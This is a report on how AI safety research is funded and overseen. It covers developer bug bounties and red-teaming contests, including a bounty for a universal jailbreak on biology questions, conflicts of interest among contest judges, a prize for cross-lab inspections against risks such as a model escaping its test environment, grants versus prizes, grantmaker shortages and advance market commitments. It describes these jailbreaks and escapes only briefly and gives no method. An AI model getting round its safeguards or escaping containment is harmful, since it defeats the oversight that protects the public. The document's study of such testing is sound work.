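Frontier developers can supply much of what outside teams lack, including strong models, compute and people who know how the systems work. But they also have an interest in the results, because a contest can show that one of their products is unsafe, make a competitor look good or turn up a method worth keeping secret. How easily that interest distorts a contest depends on whether the developer sponsors, judges or enters it.

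### Developers as sponsors

Developers most often sponsor contests by offering bug bounties on their own products. OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for a report of a severe and reproducible problem, such as prompt injection, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To save reviewers' time, OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that produce only rude language or easily found information. OpenAI decides case by case on harms outside its listed categories, so a researcher who suspects a new kind of failure can't know in advance whether OpenAI will pay for the finding.

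Two other OpenAI programmes offer more money on very different terms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) sought a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would make the model answer five questions about dangerous biology without triggering moderation. Its successor, *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), made the programme permanent and private and doubled the reward. In August 2025, OpenAI had launched a public contest in red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI launches red teaming* reports that the contest ran on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, and targeted an open-weight model that most desktop computers with 16 gigabytes of memory can run.

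| | Bio bounty, 2026 | Kaggle challenge, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | $25,000, later $50,000 | Ten prizes of $50,000 |
| Entrants | Researchers whom OpenAI vets | Open contest |
| Model | GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.6 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Task | Defeat five set questions with one prompt | Report up to five undiscovered flaws |
| Who decides | OpenAI | Seven judges, three of them from OpenAI |
| Findings | Confidential | Written report and datasets on Kaggle |

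OpenAI has a good reason to keep a working biological jailbreak secret. But its confidentiality terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so a participant can't even tell the public that the safeguard failed. OpenAI could keep the prompts private and still publish how many people succeeded and how long each repair took. Other developers would then at least know to check their own models, which may have the same weakness.

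The Kaggle contest came closer to producing a public good, because the *Red‑Teaming Challenge* rules required each team to submit a reproducible report explaining how it found flaws. OpenAI also got a lot of work for its money. *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025) lists 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions, a count that may predate the deadline. At that count, the $500,000 is about $2,400 per submission, which is less than an average Anthropic employee costs per day.

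In both programmes OpenAI chose the model. It released a larger open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on the same day but left it out of the challenge. Using the smaller model let more people take part, but its flaws are only partial evidence about the larger one. OpenAI also dropped GPT-5.5 from the biology bounty after 27 July 2026. This makes sense for a company that wants to fix its newest product, but not for customers who still use GPT-5.5.

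The wording of the task matters as much. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, points out that the Kaggle contest rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities. An entrant who showed that a well-known flaw persisted would have had little chance of winning, although the public might care more about such a flaw than a new one. None of these programmes paid for evidence about the company itself, such as whether it follows its own safety rules. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, a forum post, argues that safety researchers are too deferential to developers in general, perhaps because the two groups overlap socially.

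A sponsor can also close a bounty whenever it likes. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes one from May 2025 that offered up to $25,000 per universal jailbreak but stayed open for only about a week. In 2026 Google temporarily stopped taking product reports through its open-source bounty, according to SecurityWeek. Researchers can't build a career on such unpredictable income. Developers have less control when they only contribute to someone else's contest, as they did when they gave model credits to DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws.

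### Developers as judges and hosts

The Kaggle panel's seven judges were three OpenAI employees, Samuel Marks of Anthropic, Neel Nanda, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, Joseph Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an independent testing group. Frontier developers therefore employed five of the seven. Few people know more about how models fail, and including competitors made it harder for OpenAI to suppress an embarrassing entry. But the judges' employers might all prefer to play down a flaw that affected every company's models. These companies also gained an early look at attacks that might work on their own systems.

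A developer that hosts a contest can run entries on models that contestants never see. The Inverse Scaling Prize did something similar with Anthropic's and DeepMind's private models. But only the developer's staff can repeat such a test, so everyone else has to trust that they ran the right model and reported every result.

Engineers are trying to reduce the need for trust. Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which outsiders tested a Google model using attestation, where the computer produces a signed record of the software it ran. Google's services signed and verified the record, so the outsiders still had to trust Google. The collaborators published the method but no score. An earlier demonstration with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used GPT-2, an old and tiny model, instead of a frontier model. The technique may eventually suit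 a prize with hidden models, but these pilots do not show that a developer will let outsiders publish an unwelcome score.

Outside evaluators invited by developers to test models before release face similar limits. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that one developer's evaluators could publish their findings only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company regularly publishes summaries of outside assessments and supports assessors who want to publish more. A developer's own summary is still weaker evidence than a report the evaluator controls.

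### Developers as entrants

A sponsor can bar frontier developers, give them a separate track, or let them compete on condition that winners publish their work. In the earlier $10 million example, the outside team didn't compete once the developer entered. If the sponsor bars the developer, the team enters, but the chance of a solution falls from 60% to 12%.

Delaney suggests limiting some prizes to work done outside frontier companies, because independent researchers respond more to cash. That is a good reason to direct the money to them, but a sponsor can do so without excluding developers. Suppose it offered $8.4 million to outside teams and only a medal to developers. The outside team would just break even, and if the medal was enough to attract the developer, the chance of at least one solution would be 64.8%. The sponsor's expected payout would be about $1 million, compared with $6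 million in the open contest. The scheme fails if the developer wants cash or won't share its solution, but the earlier mathematics cases suggest that developers care more about prestige than about cash prizes of this size.

According to OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, the company "generally will not participate in Bug Bounty programs" when its staff or systems find flaws in other organisations' software. If developers with thousands of AI agents did claim these prizes, they could quickly use up the budgets of small software projects.

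Barring everyone with a conflict of interest is also difficult. In a contest that the Center for AI Safety ran with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, neither the organisers nor Scale AI's employees and current contractors could win prizes. This rule stops a sponsor from paying its own staff, but it does not cover people who left recently or hope to work there soon. A rule that did would exclude much of the field.

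Requiring entrants to publish their work avoids the question of who works for whom. Mathematics prizes have already kept some closed models out this way. For a safety prize, publishing the code may not be enough if the method works only on the developer's private model. But requiring developers to release that model's weights would keep nearly every frontier developer away. A sponsor could instead require the method to work on an open-weight model that the judges choose. Other teams could then use and check the method while the developer kept its own model private.

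### The ISPA prize

The prizes described so far reward a method or a finding, but prizes can also pay competitors to cooperate. According to 杨 (2026), in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, the nonprofit SFC was offering between $5 million and $20 million in October 2026 to non-governmental bodies for "Independently Supervised and Peer-Assisted" (ISPA) inspections. The inspections concern dangers that arise before a model's release, such as the model escaping its test environment or someone stealing it from the laboratory. Either event could harm the public and other developers.

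Each inspection involves three organisations. An independent supervisor with expertise in auditing AI starts the inspection, takes responsibility for it and acts for the public. It hires a frontier developer as a contractor to provide expert staff, compute and AI systems. A second frontier developer agrees to be inspected. If the two developers are to inspect each other, they need a second arrangement with their roles reversed.

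The money therefore pays a supervisor for persuading one company to grant access and a rival to help. Evaluators currently depend on developers' goodwill for access, and one told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* warns that tighter security will make access even harder to get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack the extensive use of non-public information that is standard in other industries' audits. A rival's engineers would at least know which non-public information to request.

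An inspection also suits a prize because anyone can check whether it took place, though its thoroughness is much harder to judge. If the full reward came as soon as two companies signed up, a supervisor could agree to a superficial visit to win their consent. The sponsor could prevent this by listing the systems and records that inspectors must see, and by paying part of the money only after a report is published. The reward should be the same whatever the inspectors find. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls on evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on their findings.

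The letter's signatories also want evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. ISPA fits that condition awkwardly, since the supervisor hires one developer to help inspect another. If two companies inspect each other, the supervisor will be paying each of them for help while inspecting it, and the companies might go easy on each other. A sponsor could reduce the risk of leniency with a rotation in which the first company helps inspect the second, the second helps inspect a third, and the third helps inspect the first. Sharing security details could also raise concerns about competition law, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) addresses.

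The prize money is small for the work involved. At Anthropic's average staff cost, lending ten employees for three months would cost $3.2 million. The minimum of $5 million would cover a team that size sent in one direction, but not teams sent in both, and $20 million would cover six teams with little left for the supervisors. Developers would have to want the result enough to pay some of the cost themselves.

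Frontier developers sometimes test each other's models without such a prize, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Labs Begin Cross-Evaluating Safety Measures as Model Awareness Issues Emerge* reports that OpenAI's reasoning models did at least as well as Anthropic's own, while the results for two of its general-purpose models were more worrying. More recently, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. ISPA would add little by paying for an audit that was going to happen anyway, so its contribution would now be mainly the rival's help and a supervisor that the inspected company did not choose.

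The sponsor also has a conflict of interest. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is to give at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more alongside other funders at a ratio of one to two. If that means $1 from Tallinn for every $2 from the others, a full match would bring the total to $20 million. Tallinn is also an investor in Anthropic, which is likely to be inspected. But International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026) reports that he has called for a moratorium on developing frontier models, which would be unlikely to protect his investment. Even so, a critical report on OpenAI would be more credible if Tallinn had no say in choosing the supervisor or the companies.

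### Money from developers' employees

Researchers who accept a grant from a developer's employee, especially an executive, may look dependent on the company they are supposed to scrutinise. Delaney argues that a prize would reduce this damage to their reputations, though not remove it, if employees endowed it, published clear criteria and left the decision to outside judges. The employees would not choose who gets the money, so winners would have no donor to please.

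Outside judges provide most of this distance between researchers and donors, and a grant programme can have them too. A developer's employees could give to a fund whose independent committee chose the projects, which would keep researchers as far from the donors as prizewinners are. Donors to a prize also usually choose its question, and in the earlier AI safety contests the question influenced what was rewarded more than the judges did. A group that needs a grant before it can compete may have to ask the same donors for it.

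Publicity, however, is a reason to involve developers. Delaney thinks a large prize needs famous backers and suggests, not entirely seriously, a $1 billion "Amodei-Altman Alignment Award". Naming it after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI would attract attention, but it would also give up much of the independence from developers that made the prize appealing.

Donations from a developer's employees don't always serve the developer's interests. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits, has accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, but only from non-executives. Its founder, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said these donors "would love to see more accountability" (Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). Refusing such money wouldn't convince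 everyone that an organisation is neutral, either. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded AI safety.

### Comparing the safeguards

Recusal, where judges step aside from entries in which they have an interest, is the most direct protection against biased scoring. Suppose three of a contest's seven judges work for the sponsor, and one entry exposes a serious flaw in the sponsor's model. The four outside judges give it 8 out of 10 and the sponsor's employees give it 3, while all seven give a harmless rival entry 6. If scores are averaged, the entry exposing the flaw loses with about 5.9, but it would win with 8 if the sponsor's employees were recused.

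| How the scores count | Entry that exposes the flaw | Harmless entry |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all seven | 5.9 | 6 |
| Average after recusal | 8 | 6 |
| Median of all seven | 8 | 6 |

The harmless entry wins on a simple average, but loses if the conflicted judges recuse themselves or if the panel uses the median (the middle score). The median keeps every expert on the panel, but it fails once most judges are biased. If five of the seven judges had worked for developers with the same flaw and had all given the other entry 3, its median would also have been 3. Recusal would still work, but it would leave only two judges.

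An independent panel avoids that problem if the sponsor can find enough people for it. Kahn notes that developers often hire away the few people with the right mix of skills for auditing, and prize sponsors need much the same people. A cheaper option is to have outsiders check a sample of decisions. The Future Fund planned to have a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, look for essays that its own judges had wrongly passed over. Five frontier developers sponsor ARC Prize while their models compete on its benchmark. ARC Prize has asked an academic panel to audit its testing and uses hidden puzzles to certify scores.

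Published criteria help only if the sponsor can't change them. The terms of GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a telecoms industry contest, let the organiser replace judges and amend the criteria at any time without notice. Fixed criteria would protect entrants from such changes, but the sponsor could still choose a bad question.

A pooled fund makes it harder for any one donor to choose the question or punish an unwelcome result. If five developers contribute equally, one that withdraws in protest takes only a fifth of the money. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a fund for independent assessors and point to the German technical inspection associations known as TÜV. The first TÜV grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a brewery's boiler exploded in 1865. Boiler owners had a strong interest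 in finding faults because an explosion could kill them. AI developers share that interest when a model might escape, but less so when a finding would delay all their products at once.

A fund for the second kind of work needs donors from outside the industry and an agenda that the industry does not control. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that philanthropists pay for prizes for technology to verify AI agreements, and that a consortium of government and industry launch them. Developers would not supply the prize money under this plan, but they could still influence what counts as verification.

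## When do grants serve safety research better?

Even a fund that takes no money from developers has to choose between grants and prizes. Much independent safety research already depends on grants. The best evidence on how grant terms affect ambitious research comes from American biology.

### Two ways to fund a biologist

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi took the grant and put almost all his effort into the third project. It worked within four years and led to a share of a Nobel Prize. Capecchi later wrote that the funding would have stopped if he had not had good results by the deadline.

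Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested whether scientists take more gambles like this when their funder tolerates failure, as Manso's theory of exploration predicts. They followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, appointed as investigators between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group was 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career awards and still needed NIH grants.

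A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a defined project, and a scientist whose project fails will struggle to get the grant renewed. Hughes usually appoints people for five years and lets them change direction at any time. If it decides not to renew an appointment, it keeps paying for another two years. The first review is lenient. Hughes dropped 15.5% of investigators at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second. Publishing more improved their chances only at the second review.

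| Papers published after appointment | Estimated effect of Hughes funding |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers among the most-cited 5% in the field | +55% |
| Papers among the most-cited 1% | +97% |
| Papers that did worse than any the scientist had published before | About +35% |

The first three estimates compare how each group's output changed over time. The last compares the two groups only after the appointments, so it is weaker evidence.

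Hughes chooses people who are already outstanding, which makes comparison difficult. Before their appointment, its investigators averaged 17 papers among the most-cited 5%, while the award winners averaged fewer than 10. Azoulay and colleagues therefore gave more weight to award winners who resembled Hughes investigators and left out people with no close match. After these adjustments, the two groups followed similar paths until the appointments. Even so, the Hughes judges may have picked scientists who were about to try something new anyway.

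Azoulay and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out. They do argue that the extra failures count against a simpler explanation, that Hughes investigators succeed only because Hughes picks the most talented scientists. But failures rose about as much as total output, so the failure rate may not have changed. The Hughes investigators also worked on newer topics and moved further from their earlier ones, which is better evidence of exploration. They had generous budgets, however, and published no more papers per dollar than the NIH-funded scientists.

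Both groups received grants, so the study can't show that grants work better than prizes. It supports long, forgiving grants over short, strict ones when the aim is exploration. But the gap in output appeared only four or five years after appointment, so a safety funder who expects AI to change radically within three years could not count on seeing the benefit.

### Work that needs the money first

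Suppose the university group in the earlier example wants to enter a contest with a $3.5 million purse, enough to break even at its 20% chance of winning. The group has no savings or collateral, so it needs an investor to put up the $700,000 cost. That investor would need the entire purse to break even. If the investor wanted an expected return of 25%, the purse would have to be about $4.4 million, and the researchers would still get only their salaries. A $700,000 grant costs the sponsor the same on average as the $3.5 million prize, and the group can start at once.

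Grants can also pay for research on questions that nobody has yet stated precisely. Economists at Yale and MIT, including Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, have a grant to study the rules and incentives around AI systems. One of their subjects is "memory design", the possibility of shaping a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets. A prize sponsor could not write a test for memory design until somebody had worked out what it should achieve.

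A grantmaker can also help improve the research question. Mendel, who funds technical safety research at Coefficient Giving, gives an example in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025). Jason Gross, a researcher, asked for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. Mendel encouraged a bigger project and, after several conversations, gave Gross and a colleague $1 million. They later founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended. Mendel told the story to recruit grantmakers, so it is surely one of the best examples available.

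Grants also suit tools that many teams need, because the work only has to be funded once. If ten prize contestants each spend $100,000 building the same software, they spend $1 million in total, when a single grant could have paid for one version that everyone could use. Delaney favours more prizes but counts the loss of shared tools and of information about failed research directions among their drawbacks. A grantee has less reason to hide a failure, because the money has already arrived, but only if the funder is forgiving at renewal, as Hughes was the first time.

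Training programmes are another shared resource that would have been hard to reward with a prize. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) quotes the funder's chief executive as saying that cohorts now have around 100 fellows, and that MATS reports over 80% of its alumni working full-time in AI safety and security.

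### Three recent grant programmes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a fund backed by governments, companies and philanthropists. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. The fund has grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so the first 60 projects could receive at most £450,000 each on average.

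Grants also waste effort. If each of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants spent a week on the forms, together they lost about 14 years of work. They would have lost much more by doing the research and then failing to win a prize.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to spend about $40 million over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research* (Open Philanthropy, 2025). Applicants first submitted 300 words, and the funder aimed to reply within two weeks and decide within about two months. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could cover anything from access to models to launching a new organisation.

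Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in its call, marked eight as favourites and set a high bar for three. Those three included new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligent systems and conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI. Open Philanthropy encouraged anyone considering several areas to avoid them, and acknowledged that the list was biased toward subjects its evaluators knew. So grants, like prizes, can steer researchers away from the least defined problems, although a grantmaker can make an exception for an unexpected proposal.

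In 2026 Coefficient Giving made a single grant four times as large as that whole call to Resolution, a new nonprofit. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and up to $52 million more, depending on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. Resolution wants to use AI systems to speed up theoretical alignment research. It also wants to pay well above nonprofit and academic norms, though without matching the equity that frontier developers offer. It plans to pass part of the base on to other researchers and to infrastructure that the field shares.

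The conditions on the last $52 million concern inputs rather than results. This makes sense for theory, where a deadline for a theorem could push people toward easier theorems. But Resolution could collect the full amount by hiring good people and using a lot of compute, even if they discover nothing.

The same $160 million would pay for nearly 230 projects like the university group's. Resolution argues for concentration, saying that developers move quickly because they have many strong researchers working closely together with plenty of compute. That seems right for work that needs all of these at once. But a great deal now depends on which problems one organisation chooses and on one funder's opinion of that organisation.

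### Gatekeepers, delay and failure

Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three people investigating grants in late 2025 and expected to give away more than $140 million that year, or about $47 million per investigator, according to Mendel. Hazell, who used to make grants on Coefficient's governance team, regularly saw the team reject or delay proposals that were probably good enough to fund, because nobody had time to evaluate them. He guesses that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants, but he spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it.

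A slow decision can end a project that the funder would have approved. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives the example of two researchers who were leaving a major laboratory to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and the Coefficient grantmaker who funded them thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them.

Overworked grantmakers tend to rely on people they know. The research nonprofit FAR.AI has $12 million from Open Philanthropy to pass on, but it restricts the programme to researchers nominated by established experts. Its *Grantmaking* page gives limited evaluation capacity as the reason. An open call doesn't solve the capacity problem by itself. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog Astral Codex Ten received 654 applications for its annual grants, which cover many subjects, and made 42 awards. The organisers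 turned down some good ideas because they couldn't examine them deeply enough to feel comfortable funding them.

According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers rely less on calculation than grantmakers in some other fields, and more on personal rules of thumb, gut feeling and conversations with their peers. An applicant whom none of those peers has met starts at a disadvantage. A prize with an automatic test would judge entries regardless of who submitted them.

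The last complaint is that grantees face few consequences for failure. Funders can attach milestones or decline to renew, and the theory of repeated grants relies on the threat of non-renewal. That threat works only if somebody notices the failure, and some grantmakers speak to a grantee as rarely as once a year. A group that loses one funder may also find another that doesn't know its record, which will become easier as new donors arrive. But the Hughes results suggest that punishing early failure would be a mistake. A sensible compromise is to be lenient at the first renewal and strict at the second, and to require every grantee to publish what did not work.

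### Will the money outrun the grantmakers?

Fortune reported in October 2026 that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Some writers on AI safety philanthropy argued earlier that year that such pledges would produce far more money than existing grantmakers could handle. They think donors who find no good advice will leave the money in charitable accounts with no spending deadline. Some of them conclude that the field needs large prizes and purchase commitments, because a grant programme needs more staff as its budget grows, while a sponsor can make a prize ten times larger without hiring anyone.

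*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives a rough idea of how thinly staff are spread. Many of its figures are best guesses, and the staff numbers include people who do not evaluate proposals.

| Funder | Expected AI safety giving in 2026 | Staff | Giving per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $250m | 2 | $125m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350m | 13 | $27m |
| Coefficient Giving | $1bn | 70 | $14m |
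| Lightcone Commons | $20m | 2 | $10m |
| Manifund | $6m | 1 | $6m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30m | 8 | $4m |

The figure for Coefficient may be too high, since its $1 billion also covers catastrophic biological risks (Coefficient Giving, 2026). But the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth comes from a frontier developer, has by far the most money per person, as the argument implies.

80,000 Hours quotes an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to all causes once both companies are public. If a twentieth of the lower figure went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.9 billion a year. At Coefficient's ratio of staff to dollars granted, funders would need roughly 130 more staff to give it away. That is a lot of people for such a small field, though it could easily afford them with billions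 to spend. But the pledges may be worth much less by the time donors sell their shares, as the FTX collapse showed.

Funders usually respond by hiring. Coefficient advertised for at least ten grantmakers and generalists in 2026. Mendel reports that when the technical team tripled in size, its grants roughly tripled too, and that the team thinks the benefit per dollar stayed about the same. This suggests that a lack of staff was holding back good grants. However, the team was judging its own choices, and most of the projects were too new to have shown results. Hiring is also slow, because Coefficient wants people who could succeed in research, and most of them would rather do research.

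Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually go unspent for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that he could name five organisations able to use an extra $10 million each. He has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recruits move millions of dollars after investigating for a month or two. He asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same if this works.

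Muehlhauser replied that some good organisations want to reduce their dependence on Coefficient, some could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard, and others are waiting for a review. Most of the new staff time on his team would go into identifying gaps in the field and finding founders to fill them, which takes longer than answering applications. So the shortage results partly from Coefficient's standards and strategy. A donor with a lower standard could spend more immediately by giving to established groups. Hazell, Mendel and Muehlhauser all wrote to attract recruits, and Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. Their agreement about the shortage is therefore not independent evidence, and Alexander's objection is a useful check on it.

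Re-granting spreads the work of choosing grants by giving many people small budgets to distribute. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 22 people who have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. Researchers can do this without leaving their jobs, and they know people whom a large funder has never heard of. But the average grant is about $15,400, and at that size it would take nearly 65,000 grants to give away $1 billion. Re-granting seems best for first grants to unknown people, with larger funders then funding those who succeed.

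Faster funding rounds reduce delay more than they ease the shortage. Manifund can decide within days, and Lightcone Commons plans four rounds a year, using a lighter version of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process. Large grants can be quick too. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, less than the two months Open Philanthropy told ordinary applicants to expect in 2025.

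Prizes would only partly avoid the shortage of experts, because sponsors need the same people who could evaluate grant proposals to draft rules and judge entries. But drafting the rules takes about as much expert time for a $10 million prize as for a $100 million one. Where a clear test exists, a prize distributes more money per expert than grants do.

### Paying now or later

Delaney advised donors with fast-growing investments to pay later. A commenter objected that researchers with equally good investments would discount a later prize by as much. Delaney answered that philanthropists can generally earn higher returns than grant recipients because they have better opportunities and can take more risk. Delaney also favored waiting because AI systems may by then be able to judge results, which would save scarce expert time.

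Suppose a donor's investments grow at an annual rate g, and a researcher discounts future money at an annual rate d. The researcher would accept a guaranteed payment of c(1 + d)ᵀ in T years in place of c today. To fund that payment, the donor has to set aside c((1 + d)/(1 + g))ᵀ now, so paying later saves money only if g is greater than d. The table is for a $1 million project, a three-year delay and a donor earning 25% a year.

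| Researcher's discount rate | Payment needed in three years | Cost to the donor today |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.16m | $0.59m |
| 25% | $1.95m | $1.00m |
| 50% | $3.38m | $1.73m |

For a group without savings, the discount rate reflects what it would lose by going without the money, or what it would pay to raise it elsewhere. A team that can't pay its staff next month may prefer $1 million now to several times as much in three years. Delaney also warns that innovators may be too poor to pursue prizes, which weakens the argument for delay. Companies and salaried academics with spare time can wait for payment much more easily than new nonprofits can.

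Unlike promising a prize, postponing grants delays the start of the research, and the donor's investment gains can't make up for a safeguard that arrives too late.

Another commenter on Delaney's essay proposed a "Rolling Hindsight" prize that would spread the payments over many years. For each of ten years, ten juries would each give $10 million to whoever had most helped things go well in that year, for a total of $1 billion. The first jury would meet one year afterwards and the last ten years afterwards. Later juries would know much more about what had mattered. But to a researcher who discounts at 50% a year, the last jury's $10 million is worth only about $173,000 at the time of the work, while a donor earning 25% a year would have to set aside about $1.1 million then to pay it. The scheme might reward people who could afford to do the work anyway, and it would need grants alongside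 it to bring in anyone else.

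## Can an advance market commitment buy safety?

Under the Rolling Hindsight prize, juries would decide years later what had been worth paying for. The sponsors of an advance market commitment (AMC) also pay after the work is done, but they specify at the start what the product must do and pay for each unit a customer takes. Sponsors have used AMCs to buy vaccines and carbon removal. AMCs for AI safety have only been proposed so far, and the main difficulty is finding a customer.

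### The terms of the contract

Under an advance market commitment (AMC), sponsors promise to top up the price of a limited quantity of a product that meets a technical standard, and later prices are capped. The AMC also tests demand, because the sponsors pay only when a customer decides to buy and contributes some money.

*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains why the buyer has to commit early. Without that commitment, a supplier must pay for research and a factory before it can agree on a price. The buyer can then offer little more than the cost of production, and the supplier will accept because otherwise it would sell nothing. Economists call this hold-up, and a supplier that expects it may never start.

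Suppose a company could spend $60 million developing a device that shows whether a data centre's chips are training a new AI model. The project has a 30% chance of success, so a success must earn $200 million above production costs for the company to break even on average. If governments want 1,000 devices, the company needs a margin of $200,000 on each. Suppose also that a device costs $50,000 to make and is worth $350,000 to a government that wants to check on a rival. A success then creates $300 million of value above production costs. Allowing for the chance of failure, the expected value is $90 million, so the project is worth its $60 million cost. But if the company expects to negotiate a price that gives it only half of the value above production costs, its margin is $150,000 per device and it won't start the project. An AMC can close the gap by promising the company another $50,000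 per device.

The sponsors may have to set aside more than that because, in the model, bargaining continues after the AMC is in place, so the supplier keeps only part of the fund. If it keeps half, the sponsors need $100 million to give it an extra $50 million. Hold-up is a realistic worry for safety products because suppliers can sell to only a few frontier developers and governments, and a government can also change the law.

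### Near and distant products

When a product is nearly ready, the main remaining task is building enough factories. A flat subsidy from a fixed fund does little to encourage this. Suppose a $1 billion fund pays $10 a dose. A factory making 20 million doses a year collects the full amount in five years, and one making 50 million collects it in two. If the fund earns interest in the meantime, both payouts are worth the same today, so a sole supplier gains nothing from the fund by building the bigger factory. Kremer and colleagues therefore recommend tying the money to the capacity a supplier promises.

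A flat subsidy can work for a product that is still years away, because a supplier that never develops it gets nothing. The supplier also knows less about its future costs, so it has less to hide in negotiations. But the standard is hard to write that far ahead, because nobody can rule out a product that meets every written requirement and is still useless.

Sponsors can't reliably reject a useless product themselves. If their money is held in an account that only a qualifying sale can release, they gain by approving the product and splitting the money with the supplier. A supplier that foresees this has no reason to do the research. Kremer and colleagues propose requiring a small payment from the customer, which they call a "kill switch". A country that has to pay even a little for each dose will turn down a vaccine that doesn't benefit it.

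### The pneumococcal vaccine

The first AMC was for a product that was nearly ready. In 2007 Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year. *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), by the same three economists, describes the terms. Suppliers could charge at most $3.50 a dose. Planners expected poorer countries to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year for ten years secured 30/200 of the fund, or $225 million.

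GSK and Pfizer each made that promise in 2010. The top-up was $3.50 a dose, so each company's $225 million covered about 64 million of the 300 million doses it would supply. Each received $7.00 a dose for roughly the first fifth of its doses and $3.50 a dose for the rest.

Gavi's *2019 Pneumococcal AMC Annual Report* tracks what followed. Gavi is the alliance that ran the scheme and helps poorer countries to buy vaccines.

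| Year | Doses bought | Children covered in Gavi countries | Children vaccinated so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7 million | 1% | 0.4 million |
| 2012 | 58 million | 9% | 10 million |
| 2014 | 100 million | 28% | 46 million |
| 2016 | 164 million | 43% | 110 million |
| 2018 | 149 million | 48% | 184 million |

In 2020, the last year of the scheme, countries bought 139 million doses, according to Precision Vaccinations (2021). By then the original suppliers' lowest price had fallen to $2.90 a dose, compared with the $137 the US government was paying. A third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, had joined at $2.00.

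Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccinations saved 700,000 lives. Gavi's report uses a similar figure for the future deaths that vaccination up to 2020 would avert, so the 700,000 is a model's estimate, not a count. Vaccinating was clearly good value, at about $83 for each year of healthy life. It is less clear how much of this benefit the AMC caused, because Gavi spent $3.3 billion of its own on the vaccines, more than twice what the AMC's donors gave, and might have bought many of them anyway.

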